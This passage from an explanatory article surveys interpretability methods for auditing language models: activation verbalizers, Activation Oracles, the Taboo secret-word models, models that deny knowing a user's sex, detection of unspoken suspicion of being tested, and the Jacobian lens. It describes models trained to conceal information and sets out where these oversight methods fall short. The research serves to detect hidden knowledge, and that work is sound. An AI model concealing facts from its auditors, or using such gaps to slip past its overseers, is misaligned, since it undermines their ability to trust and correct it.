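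The equal scores for Llama do not prove that the trained verbalizer ignored the activations. The target and the verbalizer were copies of one model, so both had learned the same facts about currencies, and a correct answer could have come from either. Using two different models might show which one supplied the answer, but when Ministral was the trained verbalizer for Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six kinds of fact.

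A verbalizer doesn't receive the target's text, so to answer from the text it would first have to recover it from the activations. To test whether this is possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama, which received no activations. This copy averaged 0.64, compared with 0.61 for the trained verbalizer reading the same layer. Reconstructions from only one token's activation were worse, and the average was about 0.3 at best.

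Li and colleagues write that reconstruction always did better than verbalization in these matched comparisons, but their figures for athletes contradict this. The trained verbalizer scored 0.68 on athletes' positions and 0.83 on their sports, while reconstruction scored at most 0.58 and 0.76. The verbalizer may have used something besides the text there, or the reconstruction may have garbled some names. Either way, the inversion test shows that the activations contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to answer in this way, but not that verbalizers actually do so.

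### People whom only one of the models has read about

A better test uses facts that the target model has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues wrote biographies of fictional people, much as Allen-Zhu and Li had done, giving each person a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. They trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on these biographies. They then gave the target new questions about the people, and the verbalizer had to name the people's attributes from the target's activations.

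There were three versions of the data. In one, the attributes were typical of people with such names. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, they invented both the names and the attributes. The results for Llama, averaged over the six attributes, were:

| Version | Text only, no activations | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical attributes | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
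| Shuffled attributes | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained verbalizer gave the right country for 72% of the people with typical attributes but for only 3% after the attributes were shuffled. It had apparently been inferring the country from the name. When it read activations from a target model trained on the shuffled data, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned. On the shuffled data, Patchscopes did best on sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers and one of its many attempts is likely to be right by chance.

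The zeros in the last row might also occur because a verbalizer that has never encountered an invented food cannot name it, even if the activations indicate it clearly. Li and colleagues therefore trained the verbalizer on invented people as well, using a larger set with at most ten possible values for each attribute. They then kept that verbalizer and replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had never read about these people.

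| Who has learned about the invented people | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target (original set) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both models (larger set) | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Only the verbalizer (larger set) | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Li and colleagues are too strict in saying that a faithful verbalizer would score zero in the last row. A verbalizer that has learned the ten possible foods would be right at least a tenth of the time by guessing at random. But the results still count against the method, because whether the verbalizer answered from memory or guessed among familiar options, its answers were no more accurate when the target knew the facts than when it didn't.

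Activation Oracles did somewhat better on a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues created 100 fictional people with shuffled attributes, trained targets on them, and had each target read only "My name is" and a name. The oracles had never read about these people. For the openly available models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to about 14% with one trained on all the oracle training data. Often only three to five people shared a given attribute, so a random guess would be right about 3–5% of the time. The extra correct answers must have come mainly from the target, since the oracle could not get them from the name or its own knowledge.

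For Claude Haiku 3.5 the figure was 35%, although the choice of oracle training data made no clear difference for that model. The oracles still missed most of what the targets could report. The trained targets answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly.

The oracles can also describe the difference between two sets of activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave the same harmless prompt to a model before and after further training on material such as risky financial advice, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. Because the prompt was the same, the difference mostly reflects the training. An auditing model could usually identify the subject of the training from the oracle's description, about as well as it could with an earlier method that needed separate tuning for each task.

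### A secret word that the training text never contains

Other researchers have built models that act on a fact but do not state it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, based theirs on the game Taboo, in which one player describes a word without saying it. Another language model wrote conversations full of hints about a word such as "smile", in which the word never appeared and the user never guessed it. The researchers then trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each on hints for a different word. To give sensible hints in new conversations, a copy has to work out its word. The training text only implies the word, much as the family table only implies Bart's great-grandparent.

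The researchers made ten attempts on each copy with each method:

| Method | Copies whose word was found at least once | Attempts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to overcome the secrecy | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Having the model continue a reply begun for it, before any hints | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
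| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

The logit lens takes activations from an earlier layer and applies the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activations into token probabilities. At layer 32, the secret word often had a high probability even though the model never wrote it. The researchers averaged these probabilities over the whole reply, discarded every word the model had written, and guessed the one or five most probable words that remained. With the sparse autoencoder, they guessed the words associated with the most active features.

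Both internal methods found more words than direct questions did, but another language model did far better by reading the hints. Anyone good at the game could infer the word from the output, so it was not privileged information. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that reading the output would work on a model that is hiding a goal, and such a model would have no reason to give clues.

In October 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and others extended the approach to two more kinds of secret. Some models gave advice suited to a user of one sex while denying that they knew the user's sex, like one of the models in Cooney and colleagues' tests of lie detectors. Others followed an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing it. An auditing model tried to guess each secret using various methods. Giving the model the start of a text and having it continue worked best overall. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders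 also helped, but less.

Karvonen and colleagues then tried their oracles on the same models, using activations from prompts and replies that did not reveal the secret. The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. It identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It equalled or beat the best prompting method for two of the three kinds of secret. The earlier methods may have done so poorly on Taboo because the prompts asked for the secrets directly, and a model can refuse such a question without first working out the word.

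In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to keep oracles from relying on reconstructed text to answer questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle then had to answer from the first part's activations. Together with other changes, this raised the average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where chance is zero. They still call the gains in capability marginal, and the oracles still often made things up.

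Sampling several answers reduces that problem. In the Taboo test, 46.6% of single answers were correct. Bauer and colleagues then drew ten answers for each case and kept a case only if at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. Out of 1,000 cases, an auditor would get 194 answers, 183 of them correct, but would lose about 283 other correct answers. The ten answers all come from one oracle, so a consistent bias could also make them agree. The researchers could measure how reliable agreement was only because they already knew the words.

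### The advantage of knowing the answer

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they know the correct answer, can confirm that it is missing from the prompt, and can see from the model's behaviour that the model uses it. They usually lack these checks, which here show that a verbalizer that names the secret has correctly reported information the model uses.

Researchers can also use their knowledge of the secret to develop the method. Cywiński and colleagues chose layer 32 because the secret words often appeared there, and they looked for single tokens because every secret was one token long. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each kind of secret and kept the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model is hiding a word, a loyalty or nothing cannot develop a method this way. All 20 Taboo models had a secret, so the success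 rates do not measure how often a method would report a secret in a model that had none.

Training a model on one narrow secret may leave unusually obvious traces in its activations. To reduce this risk, the later Taboo and user-sex models were trained on data that was 90% ordinary conversation. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using censored models instead. One test question is how human rights groups have described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees. Experimenters did not plant the secrets in these models, so they need other evidence that a model knows the answer it withholds.

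Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had to find independent evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions from their autoencoder suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language, often before the prompt gave any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a translated prompt with a reply still in the original language. These examples support the descriptions more strongly than plausible wording could, because they don't depend on the verbalizer.

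They also tested descriptions by editing them. When the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to mention a mouse, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In another test, a prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers much more often than an edit in a random direction did. The second test is better because the edited words did not name the desired output.

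Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often make false claims about the input text, although they are more reliable about its general themes. They also expect a language model given the full text to do well on the quantitative tests they used to track training. The training goal does not require privileged information either. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's early layers, so a description that just repeated the input might let it compute much the same activation.

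This matters for the researchers' claim that the autoencoder can detect when a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for safety tests than for ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. But a verbalizer that only recovered the text would show the same pattern, because these comparisons changed both the text and the model's likely belief. The descriptions also changed as predicted when the researchers steered the activations to strengthen or weaken the suspicion, a result that is harder to attribute to the wording of the prompt.

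### Asking the model about itself

Researchers can also ask the first model about its own state, without using a second model. To test whether its answer draws on that state, they need a state that an outsider could not guess. They can create one by adding a vector for some concept to the model's activations and leaving the prompt unchanged. If the model then names the concept, it has used information that an outsider reading the prompt would not have. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Jack Lindsey found in 2025 that language models can sometimes detect this change and describe the added concept.

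A success rate in such an experiment means little without control trials, in which no concept is added. If a model reports an unusual thought in 60% of trials with an added concept and in 60% of trials without one, it has not detected the added concepts.

Another control is to compare a model's account of itself with another model's account of it. Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to explain parts of their own computation and found that they did this better than a different model could. This supports the hypothesis that models have privileged access to their own computation. However, part of the advantage may arise because a model's later layers already process activations in the format that its earlier layers produce.

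Anthropic researchers investigated which internal states a model can report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. They measured how a small change in an activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, changes the final layer's activations at that position and later ones. They averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 texts:

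$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the usual output step gives a score for every token. A high score means that, averaged over many contexts, the activation makes the model more likely to output that token now or later. This method is called the Jacobian lens. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged. Each token has a corresponding direction in activation space, called its lens vector.

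Lens vectors can show what a model is about to report. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens ranked that word highly. When they swapped the lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers also tested whether the model could name a concept they had added to its activations. They told the model in a prompt that someone might have planted a thought there, and they wrote the start of its reply, which claimed that it had detected one. When they added nothing, the model was most likely to name "elephant". When they added the lens vector for "lightning" while the model processed the prompt, it named lightning instead. In tests with 100 concepts, it named the right one in most trials.

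The model did not write "lightning" earlier in its reply, so the added vector had not simply made the word more likely everywhere. But the researchers supplied the claim of detection, so this experiment could not test whether the model would have noticed anything. The set-up also made a false alarm, in this case "elephant", almost inevitable. The result shows that an added concept can determine which thought the model names when it has to name one.

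Some parts of a concept's internal representation affect such reports more than others. The researchers split the average activation a concept produced into a part made up of a few lens vectors and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They then repeated the experiment in which the model thinks of an item and names it, swapping one part at a time and keeping every change the same size.

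| What the researchers exchanged | Trials in which the new item reached the top five answers |
|---|---|
| Single lens vectors | 88% |
| The lens part of the concept | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |

When they also stopped changes in the rest from affecting the relevant lens vectors in later layers, the 5% fell to zero. A probe might therefore accurately read a concept from a part of the activations that has almost no effect on what the model can report.

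The researchers acknowledge that the connection between lens vectors and reports is partly built in, because they chose these vectors for their effect on words. More surprisingly, the same vectors affect reasoning that the model never puts into words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

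A model can also use information without relying on the representation it would use to report that information. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage while researchers swapped the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Results for eight passages followed the same pattern. An auditor who relied on the model's account would get the language wrong, even though the model's writing would show that it still had the correct information.

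Asking a question can put information into a form the model can report. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer. The model had been using the line length all along, but represented it in number words only when the question required them.

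The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the researchers regard it as an incomplete picture of what a model can report. They also caution that it concerns access to information and doesn't settle whether a model has subjective experience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short article about the research, illustrates this kind of access by contrasting an image that comes to mind with the brain's unnoticed control of posture.

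In one of the experiments, the researchers asked three Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness while suppressing the most active lens vectors in some of the middle layers. The models still wrote fluently but used much less language about feeling and sensation, whereas other changes of the same size had little effect. The same happened when the models described what another person might feel on opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The suppressed activations therefore contribute to vivid descriptions of experience in general, and a vivid self-description is not evidence that the model is observing a state of its own.
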